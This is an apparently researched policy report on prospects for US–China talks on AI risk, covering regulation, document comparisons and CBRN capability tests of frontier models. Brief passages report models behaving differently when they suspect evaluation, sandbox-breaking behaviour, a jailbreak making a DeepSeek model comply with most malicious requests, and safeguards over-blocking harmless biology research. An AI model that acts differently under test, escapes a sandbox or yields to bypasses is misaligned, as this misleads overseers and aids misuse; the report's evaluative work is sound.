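In China, inspection depends on whether a company offers a service to the public. Under the Interim Measures, a provider whose model could influence public opinion or mobilise people must register it and pass a security assessment before launch. Regulators may also examine the training data and algorithms. The provider must show, among other things, that the model upholds "core socialist values" and does not discriminate. Zhang and colleagues judge that China's rules mainly target harmful content and security problems, and do less to prevent catastrophes.

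This leaves gaps where some of the worst dangers could arise. Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, told The Indian Express that publishing a model's weights may not clearly count as providing a service. By the same reasoning, the rules might also not cover a model that a company uses only internally, for example to improve its next model. In its new framework, TC260 asks developers to check safety during training, but the framework gives outside evaluators no legal right to be present.

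Chinese officials also admit to gaps in testing. In 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) ("What version 3.0 of the framework focuses on"), Wang Zhiwei, a CAC official, says that China still lacks regular professional tests for poisoned training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safeguards. In the same article, a researcher at a state institute describes the intended system as self-assessment by companies, checks by third parties and spot checks by regulators.

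The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law, so federal testers depend largely on developers' cooperation. When developers agree, testing can happen before release, as it did with OpenAI's o1. The California and New York laws require companies to disclose their plans and report incidents, but neither requirement gives inspectors access. Amodei of Anthropic has proposed an independent evaluator with continuing access to a lab's training process, and checkpoints when a model shows specified dangerous abilities. The United States has not adopted this proposal, and China has not made a similar one.

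These differences would complicate an exchange of test results (level 4). A Chinese regulator can demand information that an American agency may have to request, but much of what the Chinese regulator demands concerns content. Before exchanging results, each government would have to find out what the other tests.

### A comparison of 44 documents

*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) is the most systematic comparison of the two countries' texts. It covers 30 Chinese and 14 American documents, collected in April 2024 and mostly dating from 2023 or later. They include laws, standards and executive orders, as well as company papers, because companies influence policy. The researchers left out international declarations because they wanted to know what each side tells its own public.

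The researchers read each document line by line in its original language and labelled 430 passages by the risk or the type of governance discussed. They then graded how far the US and China agreed on each topic: "strong" if nearly all the material agreed, "moderate" if there were important differences, and "weak" if most of the evidence pointed to different understandings. Two authors graded each topic separately and settled disagreements by discussion. The researchers did not calculate how often the two agreed, so the grades are expert judgments more than measurements.

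| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI (selection) |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little transparency for users; poor reliability | Using AI to improve safety; bringing stakeholders together |
| Moderate | Dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity; lack of robustness; bias; lack of interpretability | Model evaluations; adversarial testing; external audits; licensing |
| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; information disclosure; liability |

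The strongest agreement is thus on fairly uncontroversial subjects. Overlap was moderate on "dangerous capabilities", the category that includes CBRN weapons and loss of control. Within that category, the researchers found "quite strong overlap" on CBRN, though American documents mentioned it more often. Documents from both countries also mentioned loss of control, but the American ones did so much more often. The researchers found little Chinese recognition of AI persuasion as a dangerous capability, and no Chinese equivalent of the American worry that federal data could help someone develop weapons.

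Even on CBRN, the two sides described different dangers. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI addressed the risk that a model could help someone develop or use such weapons. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state think tank that tests models, listed hazardous chemicals as a type of illegal content, alongside gambling and pornography. A model that refuses to name a poison could pass a content test and still give a skilled chemist useful help.

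The study is now dated. In January 2025, Trump rescinded Biden's order, one of the main sources of the American passages. The study's texts also predate the first version of TC260's framework. CAICT has since moved closer to American testing. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that CAICT added deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields to its benchmark in February 2026.

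A newer comparison of these texts would still show only which dangers officials are willing to name, not how they rank them, what they spend on them or whether anyone follows the rules. TC260 mentioned AI-made chemical and biological weapons in a 2024 draft standard and then removed the passage, and outsiders can't tell whether officials had become less worried. CAICT wrote about loss of control in a late 2025 report but gave it medium to low priority, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*.

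Some of Concordia's figures measure activity more directly. According to the Korea Times, Concordia found that the monthly number of Chinese papers on frontier AI safety rose by roughly 60 percent between June 2025 and April 2026. Growth in AI research as a whole could explain part of that increase.

Concordia also found that only five of China's ten leading model developers had published safety test results with any release over the past year. The other five may still have run tests. Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, pledged in December 2024 to assess models before release, and Zhang and colleagues note that DeepSeek has reportedly tested for self-replication and hacking without publishing the results. But without published results, Washington can't tell which companies are careful.

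### Shared words with different meanings

Xi said in July that AI must be "secure and controllable". An American official would probably take this to mean that a model should resist attack and obey its operators. Arcesati points out that "controllable" in Chinese policy can also mean political control, or a preference for domestic technology. TC260 counts other countries' export controls among the safety risks inherent in AI, because the controls can cut off the supply of chips and software. If both governments signed a statement calling for "secure and controllable" AI, Beijing could cite it against American chip controls.

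The two governments' documents also differ on what counts as "malicious use". The chair's statement at the Shanghai conference called for cooperation against the abuse of AI by terrorists, extremists and criminal networks, which Washington could accept. But according to a commentary in the South Korean outlet OhmyNews, TC260's list also includes "cognitive warfare" and illegal information that threatens ideological security, neither of which appears in American documents. A Chinese regulator could therefore treat political speech as misuse.

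Each government also counts the other country's AI among the threats. China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, warned in September 2026 that American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could endanger China's critical infrastructure. In July a Chinese government database had warned of a backdoor in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The warning concerned tracking code that, according to Global Times' *Emerging risks, 'backdoor' incident*, Anthropic had acknowledged adding to catch companies that were copying its models through distillation.

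Brian Tse, who heads Concordia AI, thinks Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks but differ over "how risks are framed and prioritised". If so, negotiators could avoid some of these differences by agreeing on specific cases. Xiao suggests that the two governments identify types of infrastructure to protect and draw up voluntary lists of unacceptable AI-enabled cyber activities.

### Containment and bad faith

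Beijing suspects that safety talks are a means of containment, partly because Washington uses national security to justify export controls. In his July speech, Xi opposed "overstretching the national security concept". The state newspaper China Daily called the American executives' September appeals for slower development a "coordinated play", as quoted in CNA's version of the Reuters report on China's preparations. The charge has some basis, because Amodei's essay also recommended blocking chip sales to China and restricting distillation.

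Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* reports that some Chinese experts also question why the United States leads the conversation on AI safety when it has no basic federal rules. Others say it should strengthen its own governance first.

Even a self-interested proposal can address a real danger, and TC260 has described much the same dangers to China's own developers. Catherine Thorbecke, a Bloomberg columnist, argues in The Korea Times that talks should show each side what the other fears and is doing about it, without asking China to accept American rules, and should stay separate from chips and tariffs. An incident channel on those terms would not slow any Chinese lab. Suspicion of self-interest is harder to answer at level 5, because a limit on training would favour whichever country was ahead when it took effect.

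Washington suspects that China signs agreements and does not keep them. McGuire, the former Biden official, sees little willingness in China "to make and abide by robust international commitments" on AI safety, as quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *AI rivalry overshadows push for guardrails at Xi-Trump talks*. In Tech Times' *Trump and Xi Signal AI Safety Protocol Talks* (2026), he says that in the Biden-era talks China put catching up with the United States ahead of shared risks. An expert quoted in Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026) says Beijing used those talks mainly to gather information and often sent diplomats without technical knowledge.

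ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* concedes that critics may be right about China's record in arms control and military talks, but argues that China has become more attentive to AI risks since Geneva and that the two countries have reached limited agreements before. The complaints about Geneva also concern China's unwillingness to negotiate rather than broken promises. The two governments have made almost no AI commitments specific enough to break.

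Compliance is also easier to check at some levels than others. American officials could test an incident channel by calling it, but checking a limit on training would require inspections that neither side has agreed to. To assess the dialogue itself, the expert quoted by Axios would look at whether China sends technical specialists.

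## What model tests show about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk

Both governments list help with weapons of mass destruction among the dangers of AI, and tests of models give some idea of how close that danger is. The results are most worrying for biology. Leading models answer specialist questions better than most virologists, and they help beginners a great deal with work done on a computer. In the largest laboratory trial, however, beginners with AI models were no more likely to finish the work than beginners with only the internet. There is much less public evidence on chemical weapons, and very little on radiological and nuclear ones.

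### How researchers test for the danger

The easiest way to test a model is to ask it questions and mark the answers. The questions in the Virology Capabilities Test are about practical problems in virology experiments, and the model must pick every correct statement from a list. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 (the safety report published with the model), Anthropic reports that experts scored 0.221 out of 1 on average and the model scored 0.58. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests models, notes that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 had already outperformed 94 percent of virologists on questions in their own specialties.

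Newer tests require models to carry out tasks. Those in *ABC-Bench* (2026) involve both biology and software, and the leading models match or exceed human experts on them. In the same study, an OpenAI model wrote instructions that a laboratory robot used to join pieces of DNA. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* points out that AI agents can increasingly run biological design software themselves, which makes it available to people who could not have used it before.

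Tests like these are easy to repeat, so they are good for tracking progress. But they don't measure manual skill or the ability to notice that an experiment is going wrong. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that, compared with other recent Claude models, Anthropic's two newest models more often voiced suspicion that they were being evaluated.

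Refusal tests check whether a system turns down dangerous requests and still answers harmless ones. *BioTIER* (2026) is a set of such requests, divided into benign, dual-use (useful for both research and weapons) and high-risk. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio ran it on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before the model's release. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the model answered 99 percent of the safe requests and refused 66 percent of the high-risk ones, while the best systems refuse more than 90 percent. The result may not reflect every safeguard that OpenAI later used.

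Strict safeguards get in the way of researchers. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut the biology blocks on its public model Claude Fable 5 by about 85 percent in August 2026 because they were stopping too many harmless requests. Fable 5.2, released in November, blocks about 40 percent fewer biology requests than the version before it, but still blocks most biology research tasks. A refusal score also doesn't measure how much harm the refused answers could have done, so a weak model that refuses nothing may be safer than a strong one that refuses nine requests in ten.

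Uplift trials come closest to measuring what governments need to know, which is how much a model adds to what people can do. Researchers randomly assign participants to work with a model or with only the internet, give both groups the same task and compare the results. For safety, participants either write a plan or work with harmless materials. Most are students or paid volunteers with no wish to hurt anyone. The trials are expensive, and so slow that developers have usually released stronger models by the time the results appear.

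### Beginners at a computer and in a laboratory

The largest laboratory trial took place in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Participants worked alone on tasks that stand in for the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus that does not cause disease. Half had only the internet, while the rest could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety filters off.

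Only 4 of 77 people with models (5.2 percent) and 5 of 76 without (6.6 percent) finished the three core tasks. With so few successes, the trial could not have detected a moderate effect on completion. The group with models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, and more of its members reached almost every intermediate step. After the trial, the researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that models raised the success rate on a typical task about 1.4-fold, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a slight hindrance) to 2.62.

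The participants' experience helps explain the small effect. Models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but often got DNA sequences and reagents wrong. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model.

The effect was much larger on computer-based tasks. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of biology tasks, some lasting up to 13 hours. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without. Novices with models outscored experts working without AI on three of the four task sets that had expert scores. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were not getting the most out of them. Almost 90 percent of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

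The 4.16 figure refers to the accuracy of answers, not the chance of making a weapon. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, says the contrast between the two trials suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for laboratory work. Earlier trials fit this interpretation only loosely. Most of the table's rows come from the comparison in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026).

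| Trial | Participants | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-team trial, 2024 | 15 teams | Planning | No significant uplift |
| Anthropic, 2024 | 30 experts | Mixed CBRN tasks | No significant uplift |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 8 | Laboratory | No evidence of uplift |
| Pilot trial, 2025 | 10 | Laboratory | AI group did better, but too few people to be sure |
| Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026 | 57 novices | Computer | 4.16 times as accurate |
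| Hong and colleagues, 2026 | 153 novices | Laboratory | No significant uplift in finishing the workflow |

The 2024 trials found no effect even though they involved no laboratory work, probably in part because the models were weaker. In a trial that Anthropic ran in 2025, people planning how to acquire a biological weapon scored 2.53 times as high with Claude Opus 4 as without it. No public trial has yet repeated the large laboratory experiment with a 2026 model.

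Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters linked a fivefold uplift in a future laboratory trial to a doubling of the chance of a human-caused outbreak. The mid-2025 models probably provided much less uplift than that. The doubling is a guess, though by people who make forecasts for a living or study the subject.

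### What American developers concluded in 2026

Anthropic sorts chemical and biological danger into two levels. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, make and use a known weapon that could cause a catastrophe. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the rare specialists whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new one. In the September card, Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having reached CB-1, while conceding that it is hard to be fully confident, and judges that the model has not reached CB-2.

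The evidence came mostly from people working with a version of the model with its safeguards removed. Specialists in biological and chemical defence tried to plan catastrophic attacks with it and scored its help from 0 (no better than a simple web search) to 4 (comparable to a world-leading expert). The biologists' median score was 2, meaning it saved an expert meaningful time, and nobody gave it a 4. The model made large numerical errors and presented guesses as figures. Experts tended to catch these mistakes, but less experienced users, the people CB-1 is about, tended to carry them forward, which would hinder their efforts.

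A less reassuring result came from an exercise in which five biologists with doctorates, each paired with a specialist in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two of the teams included a plant disease specialist. Those two teams scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell them from the others, and one of the others received the highest score for innovation. With only five teams, the result is no more than suggestive, but it fits the view in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* that AI can help experts work in neighbouring fields, while people already in the field mainly gain speed.

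In June 2026, Anthropic called its decision to classify Mythos 5 as below the CB-2 threshold "a much less clear judgment" than for previous models. It thought that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. The November results for Mythos 5.2, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, show a further modest gain. Graders estimated that the work teams did with Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without it, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. No plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees that the model is below CB-2 but complains that Anthropic has not made clear what result would put a model above it.

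OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three GPT-5.6 models, including the small, cheap one, as "High" in biological and chemical risk. This label is a precaution. When OpenAI applied it to ChatGPT agent in 2025, it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, reasoned similarly about Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. "We're not claiming affirmatively we know for sure this model is risky", he said in TIME's *New Claude Model Prompts Safeguards at Anthropic*, but he added that the company could not rule it out.

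Both companies added costly safeguards because of test results, without waiting for an attack. This is weak evidence against the claim that only an incident produces action. But a company can restrict its own product alone, whereas cooperation requires two rival governments to agree. A finding of "we cannot rule it out" may be too weak to persuade officials who suspect each other's motives.

### Tests of Chinese models

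Chinese researchers had reached a similar conclusion by July 2025. That month, Shanghai AI Laboratory, a non-profit research institute, and Concordia AI published a framework with "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" that a model should not cross. According to Zhang and colleagues' study of Chinese safety policies, one red line is "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents". The laboratory then used the framework to assess 18 models in seven risk areas and published the results in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). None crossed a red line. On biological and chemical risks, the researchers could not rule out that most of the models had crossed the yellow line, and they called for more detailed study.

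This is close to what Kaplan had said two months earlier, and the methods are also similar. For biology, the Chinese framework recommends WMDP-Bio and LAB-Bench, two question-and-answer tests that American researchers developed and published. So at least some test methods already pass between the two countries through scientific papers, without any agreement between the governments. Neither test involves a person working in a laboratory, so the Chinese results have the same weakness as the American question-and-answer scores.

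CAISI, the US government's testing body, evaluated models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in September 2025. When testers used a common technique to bypass safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. The evaluation did not measure how much the answers would help someone make a weapon.

A small trial published in November 2026 compared an American and a Chinese model on that point. It tested whether Beam, a new model from Reflection, which publishes its models' weights, would help a novice more than Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. Participants wrote plans for reconstructing a dangerous virus, and graders checked the plans for 14 necessary elements. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) concludes that neither model gives novices material help.

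The data cannot support such a firm conclusion. Reflection itself reports that the trial had few participants, one extreme outlier and no statistically significant result. A trial this small could easily miss a real effect. The trial also covered only one pathogen, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory.

Because most Chinese developers publish their weights, American researchers can download a Chinese model, remove its safeguards and test it without asking anyone. Chinese researchers cannot do this with American models such as Mythos or GPT-5.6. China would therefore learn more about American models from an exchange of test results than the United States would learn about Chinese ones, which gives Washington a reason to ask for something in return.

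### Chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons

Developers usually assess chemical and biological weapons together, but most of the tests are biological. All the automated tests in the chemical and biological section of Anthropic's September card concern biology. For chemistry, the card relies on a handful of experts, who disagreed. Two likened Mythos 5.1 to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0 out of 4. Each expert's score depends heavily on the questions that expert asked, so the scores are weak evidence for either view.

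Chemical and biological attacks also face different practical obstacles. Chemical agents do not reproduce, so an attacker needs enough for the whole attack, and many countries control the sale of the ingredients. An attacker who learns the chemistry from a model still has to get past those controls. The worst biological attack could start from a very small amount of a pathogen and spread across borders, which gives the US and China more reason to care about each other's safeguards.

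The main obstacle to building a nuclear weapon is getting enough highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which a private group can hardly produce. A radiological weapon, which spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, requires a strong radioactive source, such as those used in hospitals and industry. Building one takes less expertise than building a nuclear bomb, so an AI model can help less. Guarding and tracking these nuclear and radioactive materials probably matters more than AI safeguards.

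Public tests are also scarce because much of the relevant knowledge is secret. In August 2025 Anthropic announced a filter for nuclear topics, developed with the US National Nuclear Security Administration. In early tests, it classified conversations as worrying or harmless with 96 percent accuracy. Few developers could build such a filter without a government's help, because they are not allowed to know exactly what it should block.

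Some developers don't cover all four risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises one company that covers biological weapons for not explaining why it omits chemical, nuclear and radiological ones. Anthropic's 2025 safeguards were also meant to address nuclear weapons, but the two danger levels in its 2026 card concern only chemical and biological ones.

The United States and China have worked together against nuclear terrorism without involving AI. In 2017 and 2018 they helped Ghana and Nigeria replace the highly enriched uranium in Chinese-built research reactors with fuel unsuitable for a bomb. Securing material this way protects against attackers whether or not they use AI.

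### What changes when developers publish the weights

*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes two forms of the company's best model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology safeguards, while vetted organisations can apply for the less restricted Mythos. This arrangement works only because Anthropic runs the model on computers it controls, so it can check users, watch for misuse and repair a safeguard that fails.

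None of this is possible once people have downloaded the weights. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel warn in *Beyond the Binary* (2025) that retraining a model costs little and that even well-meaning users can accidentally weaken its safeguards by doing so. There is no common standard for deciding when a model is too dangerous to publish, so one company may release a model that another would hold back.

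In May 2025, Anthropic decided for the first time that it could not rule out a model giving serious help to novices. The best Chinese open-weight models trail the American leaders by only months on general benchmarks. If their biological ability has kept pace with their general ability, freely available models passed the level that worried Anthropic some time ago. That assumption is very uncertain, because a model can catch up in programming without catching up in virology, and developers can leave dangerous material out of the training data.

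Reflection compared its model with Kimi K3 to measure marginal risk, the danger that the model adds to what people can already download. This is a sensible measure for a single company. But if every developer in both countries uses the other country's latest open-weight model as the baseline, each can truthfully report that its release adds little, while the total danger rises with every release. Neither government can stop this alone, but together they could ask developers to use a fixed baseline, such as what a novice can do with the internet and no AI.

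China's government has as much reason to worry as the US government, because a group inside China could use a downloaded model without going through any service that Chinese regulators supervise. Americans now publish strong open-weight models too, including Beam, so China is exposed to American releases as well as its own. But restrictions on publishing weights would burden China more, because publishing them is central to how Chinese companies compete.

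The US and China are more likely to cooperate on measures that leave developers free to publish their models. Before release, a developer can retrain its own model to cause harm, to see what an attacker could make it do. It can also filter weapons-related material out of the training data, which is harder to undo than training a model to refuse. The two governments could compare how well these methods work without agreeing on which models companies may publish.

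### What the two governments could share

Sharing some information about CBRN risks would help the US and China protect themselves without teaching anyone how to build a weapon, but other information would be dangerous to share even if both governments were completely trustworthy, because it could leak.

| Subject | Could share at little risk | Should withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Threats | Broad types of attacker and weapon | Details of particular pathogens or agents |
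| Model tests | Design, number of participants, scoring method | Questions, answers and participants' plans |
| Safeguards | Notice that one has failed, and on which model | The method that defeated it |
| DNA orders | Rules for checking orders and customers | Examples of orders that slipped through |

Threat categories are the easiest item to agree on because both governments have already published theirs. Officials would only have to settle on a version precise enough to use. For example, "a novice with a science degree trying to make a known pathogen" would be more useful than "misuse", which in China covers political speech.

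Sharing test methods would help the US and China compare results, which they cannot do if one country's testers count refusals and the other's run trials with novices. The two sides could agree on a minimum number of participants, what the control group may use, and whether to remove safeguards first. Each government could then test its own country's models without revealing the questions. Secrecy also matters because questions that circulate may end up in training data, after which a high score means little.

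Even with an agreed test method, each country could doubt the other's results. A government could announce that a model had passed without showing the evidence, and the other side could not check a closed model. Testers from both countries could run harmless practice problems on the same open-weight model and compare scores, which would at least show that the two teams measure the same thing.

Notice of a failed safeguard is the most useful item to share and the hardest to handle. Suppose an American company discovers that users have found a reliable way around its biology filter. A short notice to Beijing, naming the model and the kind of danger, would let Chinese authorities warn laboratories and DNA suppliers. But Chinese intelligence would also learn that a weakness exists, and the notice could embarrass the company. If the company controls the model, it could fix the fault first and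 send the notice within days. If it has published the model's weights, it cannot fix the copies others have already downloaded, so waiting has little benefit.

Screening DNA orders may be the best place to start. Someone who wants to build a virus from its genetic sequence will usually need to buy pieces of DNA. Suppliers can compare each order with the sequences of dangerous pathogens and check who is buying. Screening works whichever model the customer used, so it would limit the harm from both countries' open-weight models. Both countries need to do it, because a buyer refused in one country can try a supplier in the other.

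AI could weaken these checks. Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5.1 could design DNA fragments that would pass screening and still assemble into a working virus. The model met all the graders' criteria for only one of ten pathogens. Anthropic doubts that even this score reliably predicts whether the designs would work, and it plans to drop the test. The result is a reason to improve screening, but it doesn't show that screening no longer works. The White House's AI Action Plan already supports screening, and China could adopt compatible rules without making concessions on its AI industry.

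### What the treaty bodies can do

The United States and China both belong to the main treaties on CBRN weapons, which gives them an agreed starting point. The treaty bodies have very different powers, and none has authority over AI models.

AI tests give most cause for concern about biological weapons, but the treaty that bans them, the Biological Weapons Convention, has no inspectors. Its members could still use their regular meetings to agree on common rules for DNA screening. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons inspects declared chemical plants, and its scientific advisers could assess how AI changes the danger from chemical weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear material and helps countries protect it. It also keeps a database to which governments voluntarily report lost or stolen radioactive material, which is a useful model for reporting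 failed AI safeguards. UN Security Council Resolution 1540, passed in 2004, requires every country to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from non-state actors.

Beijing would probably be more willing than Washington to expand the role of these bodies. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a report from a Beijing-based organisation, recommends a global system centred on the United Nations, whereas Trump opposes "globalist regulation" of AI. Technical work on DNA orders or radioactive sources might avoid that dispute, because it would not give an international body power over AI companies. But treaty meetings are too slow for warning another country that a safeguard has just failed, so the two governments would need the direct channel they have announced, with someone at each end who understands biology.

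## What experts on US–China talks think is feasible

Former American officials who have negotiated with China expect less from AI talks than people who meet Chinese experts unofficially do, though both groups think the subjects of the talks matter. Few named analysts say that only an AI incident would produce concrete cooperation, and those who come closest hedge the claim or apply it only to military AI.

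### Kimmel's survey

Shortly before the September 2026 summit, Kimmel, the former US diplomat, published a survey comparing the two groups. Seven respondents were former US officials who took part in government dialogues with China under Presidents Obama, Trump or Biden. The other six take part in Track II work on AI safety. Each respondent rated twelve possible topics for a government dialogue from 1 to 5 on feasibility and value. Feasibility meant the chance that official talks would lead to meaningful progress, given the many ways US–China talks fail. Value meant the topic's importance for reducing serious risks from advanced AI.

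Both groups broadly agreed that cooperation would be valuable, but the former officials rated only two topics above 50 percent for feasibility, which presumably means an average above the midpoint of the scale. The Track II group was more optimistic about nearly every topic and considered the topics more urgent. When Kimmel combined feasibility and value, four topics scored highest.

| Topic | Former officials put feasibility above 50 percent | Among the leaders on feasibility and value combined |
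|---|---|---|
| Nuclear risk | Yes | Yes |
| Using new models to fix flaws in open-source software | Yes | No |
| CBRNe threats that AI models could enable | No | Yes |
| Biosecurity controls on models | No | Yes |
| Risks from non-state actors | No | Yes |

Kimmel recommends starting with CBRNe threats because experts can discuss them in technical terms and the two governments' interests generally align. The survey supports that choice, but the people with the most experience of such talks gave the CBRNe, biosecurity and non-state actor topics no better than even odds of success. A topic can get a high combined score because it is very important, even if negotiators doubt that talks would achieve anything.

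Nuclear risk had an advantage because Biden and Xi had already agreed on human control of nuclear weapons. Fixing open-source software (code that anyone may use and change) is attractive because organisations in both countries depend on the same programs. Kimmel notes that a statement of principles might help but that the work would require close cooperation. Such cooperation has already proved hard with Anthropic's Mythos model. The company set up Project Glasswing to let selected organisations use the model to protect their systems, and by July the project covered 150 organisations in 15 countries. MacCarthy and Schonander report that none was Chinese and that Anthropic's chief executive refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. Chinese users still benefit when a programmer publishes a repair, but finding flaws together would mean telling a rival about them while they could still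 be used for hacking.

The former officials' pessimism probably comes from experience. Kimmel recalls dialogues that China suspended, a crisis line that nobody answered, and a 2015 promise on commercial hacking that neither side could enforce. Track II participants don't have to obtain commitments, so they can count a frank discussion as a success. They also chose to spend their time on AI safety, which helps explain why they find the topics urgent.

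Kimmel cites the Plan A scenario, in which the two countries declare their computing power and pause AI training by 2029, as an extreme case of optimism. Kimmel thinks China could see such a deal as covert containment. China has been building up its nuclear arsenal to match its rivals rather than negotiating limits while behind, and Kimmel expects it to treat AI the same way.

The former officials know how negotiations with Beijing break down, but some of their experience is a decade old. The Track II participants know the technology and are in current contact with Chinese experts, though those experts may not speak for their government.

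The survey also had only thirteen respondents, all of whom Kimmel found through professional contacts and referrals. In a group of seven, one person answering 5 instead of 1 would move the average by more than half a point. Kimmel polled no Chinese officials, although any agreement depends as much on Beijing as on Washington. The results are best read as the informed opinions of a few Americans who have attended such talks and a few people who have studied AI risk.

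### From shared wording to an agenda

Kimmel took some of the twelve topics from *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui and colleagues' comparison of 44 American and Chinese documents, so the two studies are not independent.

The document study recommends a separate forum for each kind of topic. Governments would discuss tests for dangerous capabilities and ways to keep advanced AI from non-state actors. Standards bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) would deal with the reliability of commercial products, but not national security. Industry groups would work on labelling AI-generated content. Track II meetings would take up newer ideas, such as registers of models and using AI to test other AI. With separate forums, engineers could keep working on product standards even if the security talks collapsed.

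The researchers found some agreement on hacking. American officials had written about AI that could attack computer systems autonomously, and a Chinese standards committee had written about AI that produces malware. Concern about investment that might strengthen a rival country's hacking appeared only in the American texts. Both sides wanted to prevent the theft of model weights, and the researchers suggest that criminal hackers could be a common enemy here. This shared interest is limited, because Chinese companies publish the weights of most of their leading models.

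Siddiqui and colleagues warn that common ground does not show where dialogue would do the most good. Kimmel's results support this, since respondents gave the highest combined scores to weapons and non-state actors, not to the kind of subject on which the documents agreed most. Talks that began with the easiest subjects might produce agreements without reducing the dangers that worry either government most.

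### American and Chinese specialists on non-state actors

Two American and two Chinese members of the Track II dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua University addressed one of those harder subjects in a set of essays on non-state actors.

Kyle Chan is the more hopeful of the Americans and makes three proposals. The two countries could agree on safety guidelines for releasing models, including limits on the information models may give users about hacking and chemical and biological weapons. They could share information about people who have tried to misuse models, such as examples of their prompts and patterns in their behaviour. They could also set up emergency lines. Chan points out that American and Chinese police have already shared information on terrorism, cybercrime and drugs, though only to a limited degree.

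Michael O'Hanlon supports these steps but doubts that they will be enough. Biological laboratories and computers are harder to inspect than nuclear programs, which have large, distinctive sites. He sees some promise in screening people who want to use advanced DNA synthesis tools. But such measures are likely to work only if the major powers act with a shared purpose, and he ends by urging China and Taiwan to find a formula for living together. His argument implies that lasting cooperation on AI misuse depends partly on Taiwan, the most dangerous dispute between Washington and Beijing.

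The Chinese authors agree that the danger is real and that cooperation would serve both countries. Qi Haotian writes that preventing such attacks "is not a concession to geopolitical rivals", on the conditions that cooperation deals with specific high-risk uses, proceeds in small steps, and does not hold back economic development. Qi would begin with each country adopting similar safeguards on chemical and biological outputs, along with limited exchanges between regulators. The condition about development matters most for a negotiator because Qi opposes "broad limitations on capability diffusion", which could easily include restrictions on open-weight models.

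Zheng Lefeng argues that AI spreads too easily for any two governments to contain it alone. Zheng wants the US and China to revive their dialogue, agree on "red lines" and then take these to the United Nations. Like Chan, Zheng worries that attackers will seek out whichever country has the weakest rules. But Chan proposes joint US–China guidelines, while Zheng sees such an understanding as the start of a wider system to stop dangerous AI from spreading.

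All four wrote as participants in a dialogue meant to find common ground, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from officials with something to lose. But Chan and Qi both propose a specific early step, safeguards on chemical and biological outputs, and neither makes it conditional on a treaty.

### How much to ask of the talks

*A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) makes the most detailed case for modest talks. Sheehan, of the Carnegie Endowment, calls the approach "AI safety in parallel". Each country would reduce the risks from its own models to protect its own people, regardless of what the other did. Officials would exchange warnings and testing methods, and treat a binding agreement as a bonus.

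Sheehan does not expect the two governments to trust each other. The talks would show each side whether the other understands a danger, which is easier to judge than whether it will keep a promise. If Chinese officials said they were testing for a particular risk, American specialists could ask how and soon learn whether anyone had thought about it. Sheehan accepts that some safety techniques also make models more capable, but a technique that made a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable would probably be worth giving even to an adversary. Officials would rarely have such precise figures, so specialists would need to judge each case.

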